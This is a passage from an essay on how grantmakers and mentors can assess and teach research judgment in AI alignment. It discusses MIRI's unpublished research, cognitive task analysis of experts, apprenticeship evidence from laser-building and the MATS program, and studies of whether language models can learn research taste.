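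The harm to everyone else is clearer. Soares listed three possible causes of the failure, and outsiders can't investigate which is right without the technical details. Another group could spend years on a similar approach and fail for the same reason. If the theory was sound and MIRI just carried it out badly, another group might have succeeded with it. Van Nostrand advised sheltering an idea until it is strong enough for criticism, but MIRI was still sheltering this one when it had mostly given up on it.

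Funders kept supporting MIRI after it stopped publishing most of its work. In 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,652,500 over two years and said its view of the basic arguments for and against funding MIRI had changed little. In 2020, MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, equal to more than half of what it spent that year. MIRI had a track record and well-placed people to vouch for it. Funders would probably demand more written reasons from an unknown researcher who kept her methods secret, and would be less likely to fund her.

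MIRI later scaled back its ambitions for alignment research. By the time of *MIRI’s 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024), it was hiring for communications and technical governance, and preparing a book to explain its views to the public.

A funder can back secret research without relying on trust alone. In 2016, for example, two people Open Philanthropy relied on reviewed the confidential result. A funder could ask such reviewers to check the work every year, and ask the researchers for dated predictions of what it will show by the next review. If the researchers give up, the reviewers could help them decide how much they can safely publish about the failure.

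## Cognitive task analysis: drawing out what experts cannot readily say

When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI, Nate Soares couldn't convey why MIRI had picked its particular mathematical puzzles. Psychologists who interview experts would probably have asked him about one past decision, because they have found that experts struggle to explain how they judge things in general. Soares might have described the week when he chose one puzzle over another, what he had been reading or calculating, and what he nearly did instead.

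These psychologists call their methods cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation techniques for drawing out the cues and decisions behind expert performance. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking toward downtown and counting how many floors she could see before the buildings disappeared. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., she knew that pilots wouldn't take off until after lunch. She could easily state this rule, but no official manual would have contained it.

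### Going over one decision four times

Gary Klein and two colleagues developed the critical decision method in 1988. They were studying fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to the *Critical Decision Method* page on Klein's website. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) extended an older technique for interviewing people about important incidents by adding questions about which cues experts notice and what they regard as typical.

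In the version Brown, Power and Gore (2024) describe in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, the interviewer and expert go over a single event four times.

1. They choose an incident. It should be a hard case in which the expert made the decision herself and her choice affected the outcome. She tells the story from start to finish, with few interruptions.
2. They build a timeline. The interviewer retells the story from his notes, and she corrects him. Together they put the events in order and mark the decision points, where she might have acted differently. Power and Alison, who interviewed 31 emergency responders, asked them to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and choose its key scenes.
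3. They go through the decision points in detail. At each one, the interviewer asks what she was looking at, what she wanted to achieve, whether it reminded her of an earlier case, and which other options she considered and rejected.
4. The interviewer asks "what if" questions. Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support*, interviewed ten doctors about difficult antibiotic cases, and asked how they would have responded to a different pathogen. Other interviewers ask what a novice would have done.

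The interviewer has to know the subject fairly well. Before Hoffman interviewed experts who interpret aerial photographs, he studied the basic concepts of their field, because asking them "What is limestone?" would have wasted their time. Someone interviewing an alignment researcher would need to follow a discussion of training runs without stopping for definitions.

Psychologists also use think-aloud protocols, in which an expert talks while doing the task, and concept mapping, in which she and the interviewer draw her ideas as boxes joined by labeled lines. Thinking aloud doesn't depend on memory, but few people can do it throughout a decision that takes six weeks. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, counted 36 studies that used the critical decision method and only four that used think-aloud exercises.

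### What surgeons leave out

The most direct evidence that such interviews are needed comes from surgery. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, including the education researcher Richard Clark, filmed three surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy to a trainee. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. A researcher then reviewed the films and interviewed each surgeon about their decisions. The team used the interviews to write a checklist of 26 essential steps and a separate list of decision points, and compared what the surgeons had taught with both lists.

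The most thorough surgeon had explained how to do half of the steps and mentioned 43 percent of the decisions. The other two had explained 30 and 26 percent of the steps, and mentioned 25 and 38 percent of the decisions. Their department considered all three outstanding teachers. Sullivan and colleagues think that practice had made the skill automatic, so the surgeons no longer had conscious access to parts of it.

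The lists came from the same three surgeons and a single interviewer, so nobody independent had confirmed that every item mattered. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) partly fixed this by interviewing three more surgeons and compiling a master list of 46 steps for a cricothyrotomy, which opens a patient's airway through the neck. Three surgeons who had taught the procedure on film left out, on average, 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions. In their own interviews, they described 44 percent of the list from memory and 66 percent with prompting.

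Prompting therefore recovered about ten more steps but still left a third of the list missing. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* compared ways of getting surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt into the femoral artery. Cognitive task analysis produced descriptions about 70 percent more complete than the surgeons' unaided ones.

A surgeon under questioning might add steps that make no difference, so a longer description isn't necessarily better. Training studies are a better test than length, because trainees have to learn something from what the experts said. In 2013, Tofel-Grehl and Feldon combined 20 studies of training built on cognitive task analysis. Brown and colleagues report the average effect in those studies as a Hedges' g of 0.871. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the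 scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee in these courses did better than about 81 percent of trainees in the comparison courses.

The effect is large enough that it would be surprising if the experts had mostly been making things up, but it varied a lot with the type of interview and the kind of training. The interviews also take a lot of work, so some of the benefit may have come from a more carefully prepared course. And an instructor can usually tell whether a trainee has inserted a tube correctly, while nobody can yet tell whether a student has learned to choose the right alignment agenda.

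### An interview about a dropped project

None of the studies described so far tested the method on alignment researchers. A closer precedent is *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development*, a Bell Labs paper on using the critical decision method with programmers who were expert at debugging complex systems. An invented interview can show what the method might add in alignment.

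Suppose the grantmaker pays another interpretability researcher to interview the applicant who works on small networks. Two years ago, the applicant was listing the concepts that a small network's neurons responded to. She dropped that project and began to study at what point in training a network learns a concept. In her report to her funder at the time, she wrote that the lists wouldn't scale to larger models.

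She chooses this switch as the incident and tells the story much as she did in the report. She tried the method on a larger network, it went badly, and she moved on. The interviewer then retells the story with her experiment logs open. According to the logs, she wrote the first code for the new project nine days before she ran the test on the larger network, so the failed test can't have started the switch. She is surprised, because she had believed her own report. The interviewer marks the earlier date as the decision point and asks about that week.

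| Probe | Her answer (invented) | What someone can now check |
|---|---|---|
| What were you looking at when you first had doubts? | Two lists side by side. I had retrained the network with a different random seed, and about half of the concepts on the first list were missing from the second. | Whether her logs contain both lists, and whether they are from before the switch. |
| Did that remind you of anything? | Two earlier results of mine that changed when I retrained. Neither held up. | Whether she has forgotten other results that changed on retraining and did hold up. |
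| What were you trying to achieve? | A way to catch a model learning to deceive. A list that depends on the seed is no use for that. I also had a conference deadline in June. | Whether the new project offered a quicker paper. |
| What else did you consider? | Retraining ten times and keeping only the concepts that appeared every time. I expected to lose more than two thirds of them, so I didn't try. | Her prediction. Anyone with the code can run the ten networks. |
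| What if the lists had matched, but the test on the larger network had still failed? | I would have stayed and tried to fix it. | What she does the next time a result is stable but doesn't scale. |
| What if nobody in your office had been studying how concepts form? | I might have waited a month or two. | When she and her officemate first discussed it. |

The reason in her report was false, but the reason that came out in the interview may be better. Other people can test whether the lists change with the seed, and her doubt applies to any method that depends on such lists. She probably wrote about scaling because funders understand it. A grantmaker who asked only for a written justification would have received the scaling reason, which sounds more respectable, and might have wasted time checking it.

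The interview also showed that she may have switched partly for less flattering reasons, namely a deadline and her officemate's enthusiasm. Neither reason makes the new project a bad one, but if the grantmaker has treated her and her officemate as two people who independently found it promising, he should give their agreement somewhat less weight.

So far, he has only her word that the unstable lists influenced her. He can test this against her notebooks, which cover 60 experiments. Suppose the result changed on retraining in 15 of them, and she dropped 12 of those 15 lines of work but only 9 of the other 45. She would then have dropped 80 percent of the lines with unstable results and 20 percent of those with stable ones, which would be good evidence that she relies on this cue or something closely related to it.

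The notebooks can't show that the cue is a good one. She stopped work on 12 of the 15 unstable results, so nobody knows how many of those 12 were worth pursuing. To find out, the grantmaker could pay a student to continue four of them, chosen at random. This would cost far more than the interview, but without the interview he wouldn't have known which abandoned experiments to continue.

### Choosing whom to interview

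Cognitive task analysis assumes that the interviewer has found an expert, which is difficult. Brown and colleagues cite an estimate by Klein that experts make up only 2 to 3 percent of a workforce. Hoffman recommends choosing them by their experience, their measured performance or their colleagues' ratings, and ideally by more than one of these. Islam and colleagues required board certification in infectious disease, at least five years of full-time clinical work and recognition by peers. Their ten doctors averaged 18.5 years of experience.

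Alignment researchers could meet similar standards for small decisions. An interviewer could pick the people who most accurately predict the results of their colleagues' experiments and ask them what they look for. Choices of agenda rarely give researchers the feedback that builds reliable intuition, and the interviewer would have no measure of performance on them. He could select people only by reputation and years in the field, and someone who had worked for 15 years on a mistaken agenda and become famous for it would meet both criteria.

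The interview wouldn't expose her mistake. Brown and colleagues write that the interviewer's role is only to understand how an expert reached her choice, not to judge whether it was valid. An interviewer could have learned exactly what the physician with the unwashed hands was feeling for on his patients' tongues and taught other doctors to do the same.

Interviewees can still invent reasons, as Brown and colleagues concede. They reply that the method isn't meant to recover precisely what happened. That may be enough for someone studying how managers think, but a grantmaker about to pay for a person's judgment needs to know what that judgment was based on.

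### Several experts and dated records

Interviewing several experts helps reduce omissions. In the study of the airway procedure, each surgeon described about 66 percent of the master list after prompting. If three such surgeons forgot steps independently, all three would miss only about 4 percent of the list (0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34). In practice the share would be higher, because surgeons who trained in the same way probably overlook the same steps. A step that every surgeon overlooked wouldn't be on the master list. Brown and colleagues cite a minimum of three to five experts.

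In alignment, the most useful people to compare may be those who faced the same evidence and decided differently. Suppose another researcher saw the same unstable lists and carried on. If he never noticed that the lists differed, she may have a skill that he lacks. If he noticed but thought the missing concepts were unimportant, they have a specific disagreement to test. The interviewer should also ask a few newcomers the same questions. If they mention random seeds just as quickly, the interviewer has found standard advice, and her particular skill must lie elsewhere.

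Records made at the time help experts remember what they did and help guard against invented reasons. In *Dissecting cardiac surgery* (2021), researchers used video clips of heart operations in interviews with nine experts and compiled a list of 137 distinct cognitive processes. Alignment researchers rarely film themselves, but their software dates every experiment and code change, and they discuss results in written messages. An interviewer can show a researcher the graph she was looking at on a given day and ask what she noticed. The interviewer should let her tell the story first, though, because someone who has just reviewed her logs can easily make her account fit them.

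Good records and several interviews still won't show whether a cue works elsewhere. The forecaster's rule about the tenth floor was valuable in her city but would be useless to a colleague in a town without tall buildings. The researcher's habit of retraining with a new seed has the same weakness. She can retrain a small network ten times in an afternoon to see whether a list of concepts changes, but nobody will do that with a company's largest model, so her cue couldn't be observed there even though it might be just as informative.

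The forecaster could explain that her rule worked because the highest floor she could see showed how far above the ground the fog began. Knowing this, a forecaster elsewhere could look for another landmark. An interviewer should ask the researcher for the same kind of explanation. If she thinks unstable lists are a sign that the method is picking up noise, someone working on a large model could look for noise without retraining.

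### Cheaper interviews and language models

The full method takes too long for routine use. Sullivan and colleagues report that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise. A grantmaker who did this for a hundred applicants would need at least 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work.

He could use the full interview only for large grants and a shorter one for the rest. Hoffman's manual includes an abbreviated form, the Recent Case Walkthrough, in which the interviewer asks the expert to describe her most recent problem, helps her build a timeline, and then goes through it with questions about the information and knowledge she used. Asking for the most recent problem also prevents a grant applicant from choosing a case in which her instincts were unusually good.

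Language models might make longer interviews affordable. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) compared interview questions written by a language model with questions written by people and found them broadly comparable. But the model's question about potential partners was so generic that it missed something crucial that an expert in the field would naturally have asked about. The paper warns that without expert review, such gaps would produce a consistent but incomplete account of the expert's thinking. A grantmaker reading a fluent transcript would have trouble noticing what the model didn't ask.

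Developers also want experts' reasoning as training data. *BC Protocol* (2026) proposes eliciting it through a structured dialogue between two experts. Earlier engineers interviewed experts to write if-then rules for computer programs, but the newer approach seeks natural, complete chains of reasoning in ordinary language. A grantmaker would find such chains easier to read than rules but harder to test, because they may not make a definite prediction about what a researcher will do, as a rule like "If half the concepts change on retraining, stop" does.

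A language model could also infer an expert's cues without an interview, by reading logs of her decisions and proposing rules that fit them. These rules may not match her actual reasoning, but someone can test them by checking whether they predict her next decisions. If they do, a grantmaker may not care whether she would recognize them. This approach suits a researcher's choices about debugging and experiments, because her logs contain thousands of debugging decisions and dozens of decisions about experiments. It would be much less useful for her choice of research agenda, because many different rules would fit the two or three agendas she has chosen so far.

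## Mentorship and the teaching of research taste

An interviewer can record only what an expert puts into words, but a student who works beside her for a few months may learn things that neither of them would think to mention. Suppose the researcher with the small networks takes on such a student. In his first week, he shows her a graph with a spike early in training, a line that wobbles, and two concepts that appear in an unexpected order. She ignores the spike and the wobble and asks him to retrain the network with a new random seed. By the tenth graph, he has stopped worrying about spikes and retrains before showing her anything, though she never stated a rule and may not know that she has one.

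He learned partly from her corrections, which she made while he was still looking at the graph, so he could connect them to details neither of them had named. He also learned from what she ignored. He couldn't have learned to ignore the spike from a written report of the experiment, because she would have left the spike out.

A mentor may ignore early spikes only because the software she uses always produces them. If her student learns to ignore them without learning her reason, and then moves to a different program, he could miss something important and have no way to know.

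### Building a laser from written instructions

The classic evidence that scientists pass on skills in person comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who were trying to copy a new laser. The case suited him because a scientist could easily tell whether a copy worked. Gas lasers can produce more power at higher pressure, but electricity then tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defense laboratory avoided arcs by sending very short pulses across the gas, and announced its "TEA" laser in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He later interviewed scientists at five North American laboratories, including the Canadian one.

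Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from another laboratory through visits, phone calls or a transfer of staff. Scientists twice tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself.

Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you did something, but never enough for others to do it. Some laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they didn't know to ask about.

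Even scientists with nothing to hide left things out, because they didn't know what mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which everyone then thought insignificant. Only an experienced visitor from the Canadian laboratory noticed this. In another case, scientists with a working laser gave others the equations for the shape of its electrodes and led them to believe that the metal had to match the equations very closely. One laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. But another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

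Someone could easily have written down that the shape of the electrodes doesn't have to be exact. Much of what the physicists lacked was therefore knowledge that people could have stated but hadn't. The electrodes also show that experts can pass on a mistake as easily as a skill. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000 by cooperating on this.

Collins conceded that he had chosen an unusually suitable example, a new field in which much of the scientists' knowledge was visible in their equipment. He also accepted that someone might one day build the laser from published sources. But Collins (2001), a later study of measurements on sapphire, lists research that also found tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons development, biological procedures and veterinary surgery. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins compared science to learning a language or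 a culture.

The laser study is weaker evidence about research taste, because the physicists had already chosen their problem and needed help only with carrying it out. In the podcast interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah, one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers, calls the ability to pick good problems and good ways to attack them "taste" and the ability to carry out the work "technique". For technique, he recommends programming side by side with someone skilled, because people pass on a lot that way that is hard to communicate otherwise. He thinks taste is probably harder to develop. It is also harder to find a teacher for, because a physicist could choose to learn from someone with a working laser, but an alignment researcher can't show that her agenda will make advanced AI safe.

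### Exercises for taste

In a rough note, *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Olah offers ways around the slow feedback on research ideas. Most of his exercises replace it with feedback that is worse but far more plentiful. He suggests that researchers:

- write down a list of ideas and have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10
- notice when someone else tries an idea they had, and compare the result with what they expected
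- interview other researchers about how they choose problems
- read the history of science to see why some people worked on important questions that their contemporaries ignored
- ask where their own community's taste has been wrong in recent years

In his 2025 advice, Neel Nanda divides taste into four components: gut feeling, knowledge of the field's concepts and results, a sense of which problems matter, and enough conviction to persist. A newcomer can get much of the knowledge from papers, but developing gut feeling takes many examples, and Nanda thinks a mentor is probably the fastest source of them. He advises students to predict a mentor's answer and her reasons before asking a question, study the predictions they got wrong, and restate her reasoning to her in their own words.

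Olah's rating exercise works well with Nanda's advice to predict. For example, a student could write down five ideas, rate them, and guess how the mentor will rate them.

| Idea | His rating | His guess at hers | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a known result on a network ten times larger | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Invent a score for how clearly a network represents a concept | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Follow one concept through training with 20 random seeds | 7 | 8 | 8 |
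| Look for concepts that disappear late in training | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Draw an interactive map of every concept in a network | 9 | 6 | 2 |

His guesses are off by three points on average, and his guess about the score is the furthest off. When he asks about the score, she says it "feels like a swamp". He asks what would make it feel better, and after some thought she says she can't imagine a result that would show the score was wrong. He sees that the map has the same flaw, while the ideas she liked could all fail visibly. He writes down the rule that a good idea should be able to fail, and uses it to predict her ratings of five new ideas the next week. If his average error falls to one point, he has learned something about her taste that she hadn't put into words before he asked.

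The student has become better at predicting his mentor's ratings, but he doesn't yet know whether he has become better at choosing projects. Random errors in her ratings will tend to cancel out over a hundred ideas. But if she underrates theoretical work, more ratings won't correct the mistake, and he will learn it too. When they disagree, Olah suggests discussing it or running the experiment. The student could spend two days building a crude version of the score and see whether it predicts anything she cares about.

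Some researchers who replied to Olah distrusted mentors more than he did. Christian Szegedy said that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that everyone at first called most of his best work useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov told students not to listen to established researchers at all, and admitted that the same rule could be applied to his own advice. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's remark but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be asked for advice. He also thought many doctoral students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start.

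Nanda wrote *How I Think About My Research Process* for people in mechanistic interpretability, and hoped it would also be useful in any empirical science with short feedback loops. A student choosing a ten-year agenda is outside that scope.

### How MATS teaches

MATS organizes this kind of apprenticeship for more than a hundred people at a time. Each of its streams brings fellows and mentors together around a shared research agenda, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* describes a ten-week program that starts on September 28, 2026, and pays fellows $5,000 a month. MATS also gives fellows a computing budget of $8,000 a month and covers their housing, meals and travel. This is its first autumn cohort, part of a move to three cohorts a year. Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts MATS accepted about 80 percent of those who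 did.

In ten weeks, a mentor can correct dozens of a fellow's decisions about experiments, but she will rarely have time to find out whether the fellow's research problem was a good one. Even with a year's extension, they may see how only one or two choices of problem turn out. The program is therefore better suited to teaching the kinds of taste that get quick feedback.

The most detailed account of how MATS chooses fellows is an unsigned and apparently internal analysis, MATS (2026). About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. A language model screened the applications and scored those that passed, mentors reviewed about 600 applicants, and about 120 received offers, or one in 18 of all applicants. In three earlier cohorts, application materials explained only 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in how mentors later rated the fellows. A coding test predicted who got in but had almost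 no relation to those ratings. Both comparisons with mentor ratings cover only admitted fellows, which makes any predictor look weaker, but they suggest that funders should not overestimate how much they can learn from an application.

MATS also tried to test taste directly by asking applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores of 393 applicants with the mentors' choices. Mentors' ranked lists included 47 percent of the applicants in the top scoring tier and 12 percent of those in the bottom tier. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63 percent of the time. The scores barely correlated with the rest of the application, so the exercise seems to measure something different. But mentors may have seen the scores before they chose, and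 nobody yet knows whether high scorers do better research.

The test was also easy to cheat on. MATS flagged 24 of the 393 applicants for misusing AI tools, and those 24 averaged 64.2 points, about the same as the top tier's 64.4. They had apparently written convincing assessments of a research direction without having good research judgment themselves. Grantmakers who read written justifications face the same problem, and usually no one flags the faked ones.

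MATS reports that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and that the program has produced more than 215 publications in four years. About 10 percent of alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. All these figures come from MATS, and none compares fellows with similar people who didn't take part. A program that accepts one applicant in 18 would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. MATS could learn more by following the roughly 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list and comparing them with the fellows it only just admitted.

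MATS's figures don't show whether alumni gained taste in particular. In a 2025 survey that 123 alumni chose to answer, 32 credited MATS with increasing their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. "Research or technical skill" could mean taste or just better coding. Mentors' ratings don't separate the two either. Mentors score fellows on four qualities, but one overall impression explains 60 to 70 percent of the variation in their scores.

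### What else apprentices learn

A fellow who learns from a mentor what to ignore will also learn to ignore things the mentor has wrongly overlooked. How much this matters depends on how far mentors differ, and a recent experiment suggests that they differ a lot. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten safety researchers to judge 135 research proposals written by a language model. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience, and four of them scored each proposal. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed only 53 percent of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

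The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person's new preferences with those of researchers in a different pair, so that nobody could look right just by persuading a partner. Agreement across all revised preferences was 49 percent, no better than before. But when researchers reported strong confidence after the discussion, others agreed with them 68 percent of the time. The discussion may have helped people recognize which of their judgments were reliable, though the 68 percent comes from only 65 comparisons.

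Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A mentor could correct either in a sentence. But 23 percent came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and another 21 percent from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. A student who copies a mentor on these questions is taking one side of an open dispute, perhaps without knowing that the dispute exists.

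Experienced mentors might agree more often than these researchers did. The researchers compared proposals that answered the same question and had passed several rounds of filtering, so the differences may have been small, and some proposals were outside their specialties. Still, a student who wants to learn more than one person's preferences should ask two mentors with different agendas to rate his list of ideas. He can give more weight to the ratings they agree on, and ask for reasons where they differ.

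Mentors who work at AI companies may pass on their employer's outlook in the same way. If a company researcher never mentions a problem, her fellow can't tell whether she thinks it is unpromising, has never considered it, or knows that the company wouldn't let her publish on it. He will learn to leave it alone in all three cases. Olah similarly warns that doctoral students who bend their interests to what their advisor will accept can end up with ideas "optimized for compromise rather than quality". He advises such students to move, or to adopt the group's interests for a while and try to exercise good taste within them.

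A fellow can protect himself somewhat by asking his mentor why she leaves some things out. Olah suggests finding a neighboring school of researchers with very different taste, stating the strongest version of its view, and explaining why one agrees or disagrees. A fellow who tries this with his mentor may find that she has a good argument against the other school, or that she has never read its work.

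Apprenticeship also favors people who already know someone. In 11 of the 12 exchanges in Collins's study, the laboratories had dealt with each other before or had some personal connection. One exchange came about because a scientist had been best man at a colleague's wedding. The only one that began with only a letter seemed fragile at first. In MATS's analysis, a reference from an AI safety organization predicted admission better than any other kind of reference. Mentors may be right to trust such references, since the people who write them know what the work requires, but an applicant from outside the field has nobody to ask for one.

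Olah thinks outsiders can write to researchers directly. He says 99 percent of the unsolicited emails he gets are terrible, so a good one is easily the best he receives that week. He has spent a week writing some of his own emails, and he recommends showing an understanding of the recipient's work. This approach requires no connections, but it favors people who explain themselves well, so it won't help someone who has good judgment but explains themselves poorly.

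Mentors are also unevenly spread across the field. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors and asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have about 80 places. *MATS mentor selection* explains that MATS wanted to base its decisions on how experts with a range of perspectives viewed different research directions. This helps protect against any one person's blind spot, but a direction that few experts understand will probably get few places, and its mentors will train few successors. A year earlier, 52 percent of the presentations by MATS fellows had featured interpretability. If former fellows go on to mentor in the areas they trained in, popular agendas will gain mentors faster than unpopular ones, even if the popular ones aren't better.

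### Paying newcomers to start from scratch

A newcomer who wants to work on what Tsvi Benson-Tilsen considers the central problems of alignment will struggle to find a mentor. Benson-Tilsen has discussed paying newcomers to spend one to four years investigating these problems for themselves, which he calls the obvious guess at how to find out whether someone can contribute. One reason he gives for making it a full-time job is that even when he pushes himself, he can seriously investigate only one question at a time.

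He concedes that it would be expensive for everyone involved. At the $5,000 a month that MATS pays, supporting one newcomer would cost $60,000 for a year or $240,000 for four, not counting housing or computing. The stipend for a ten-week fellowship is about $11,500, so a funder could pay about 21 fellows for the price of supporting one newcomer for four years.

The cost falls if people stop early. Suppose a funder supports 20 newcomers, and 15 give up after a year while five stay for all four years. The stipends come to $2.1 million instead of $4.8 million. That is less than the $3.75 million Open Philanthropy granted MIRI in 2017, but MIRI had a track record, which these newcomers would lack. Benson-Tilsen believes people usually notice fairly quickly when they aren't making progress. He also thinks the work may require perseverance, in which case some of the 15 might have succeeded if they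 had stayed.

There would be drawbacks for the newcomers too. Benson-Tilsen warns that for most people the attempt may be "a waste of hope". Someone who spends four years on questions nobody else is asking may end up with no publications, no references and no colleagues who can judge what she learned. The funder will still have to decide whether her ideas are any good, and he may be no better at this than at the start.

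A mentor could help such a newcomer without giving her an agenda, by looking for flaws in her proposals for aligning an AI system. If he only criticizes, she learns how proposals fail but still has to come up with them herself. His blind spots would affect which flaws he finds, but she could answer his objections, which she can't do with a problem he never mentions.

### Whether AI systems can learn taste

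If a student can learn taste from examples, a language model might too. What it learns will depend on whether the examples record which projects succeeded or which projects experts liked. Wen and colleagues trained their model on how pairs of competing ideas had performed, and it beat human experts. Baig and colleagues tested whether models could predict what safety researchers prefer. From their ten researchers' scores, they chose 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher had a strong, confident preference. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that preference 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and none of the others was clearly better than chance.

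The models made some of the mistakes a bad apprentice makes. When Baig and colleagues showed them examples of researchers' past preferences, the models often looked for simple patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. The examples improved some models' accuracy but not others'. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the experimenters removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, in a test of only 18 pairs.

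Even a perfect score on this test would show only that a model shares the researchers' preferences. If those researchers have a blind spot, the model would have it too, and a company that used the model to screen thousands of proposals would apply the same blind spot to all of them.

AI systems do better when they can try their ideas and measure the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the failures and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and giving the systems human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues suggest that current systems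 may not need experienced researchers' guidance for this kind of work.

The result counts against the view that experienced researchers' hunches are always valuable. When someone can easily test many methods against a good benchmark, which one she tries first may matter little. But people had already decided that these ten failures were worth fixing and had built benchmarks to measure them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the slower kind of taste that researchers use to choose problems nobody knows how to measure. Some of the work came from Anthropic, which sells AI systems and has an interest in showing that they can do safety research.

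Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reached a less favorable result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July. In their case studies, the original researchers rejected the agents' work. These researchers knew the questions well, which gives their judgment weight, but they may also have favored answers that resembled their own. Case studies can't show how often agents would fail, or whether the agents lacked taste or some other skill. A later experiment could ask researchers to judge work by agents and by people without knowing which was which. It could also let the agents choose their own questions, and check a few years later whether anyone had built on the answers.
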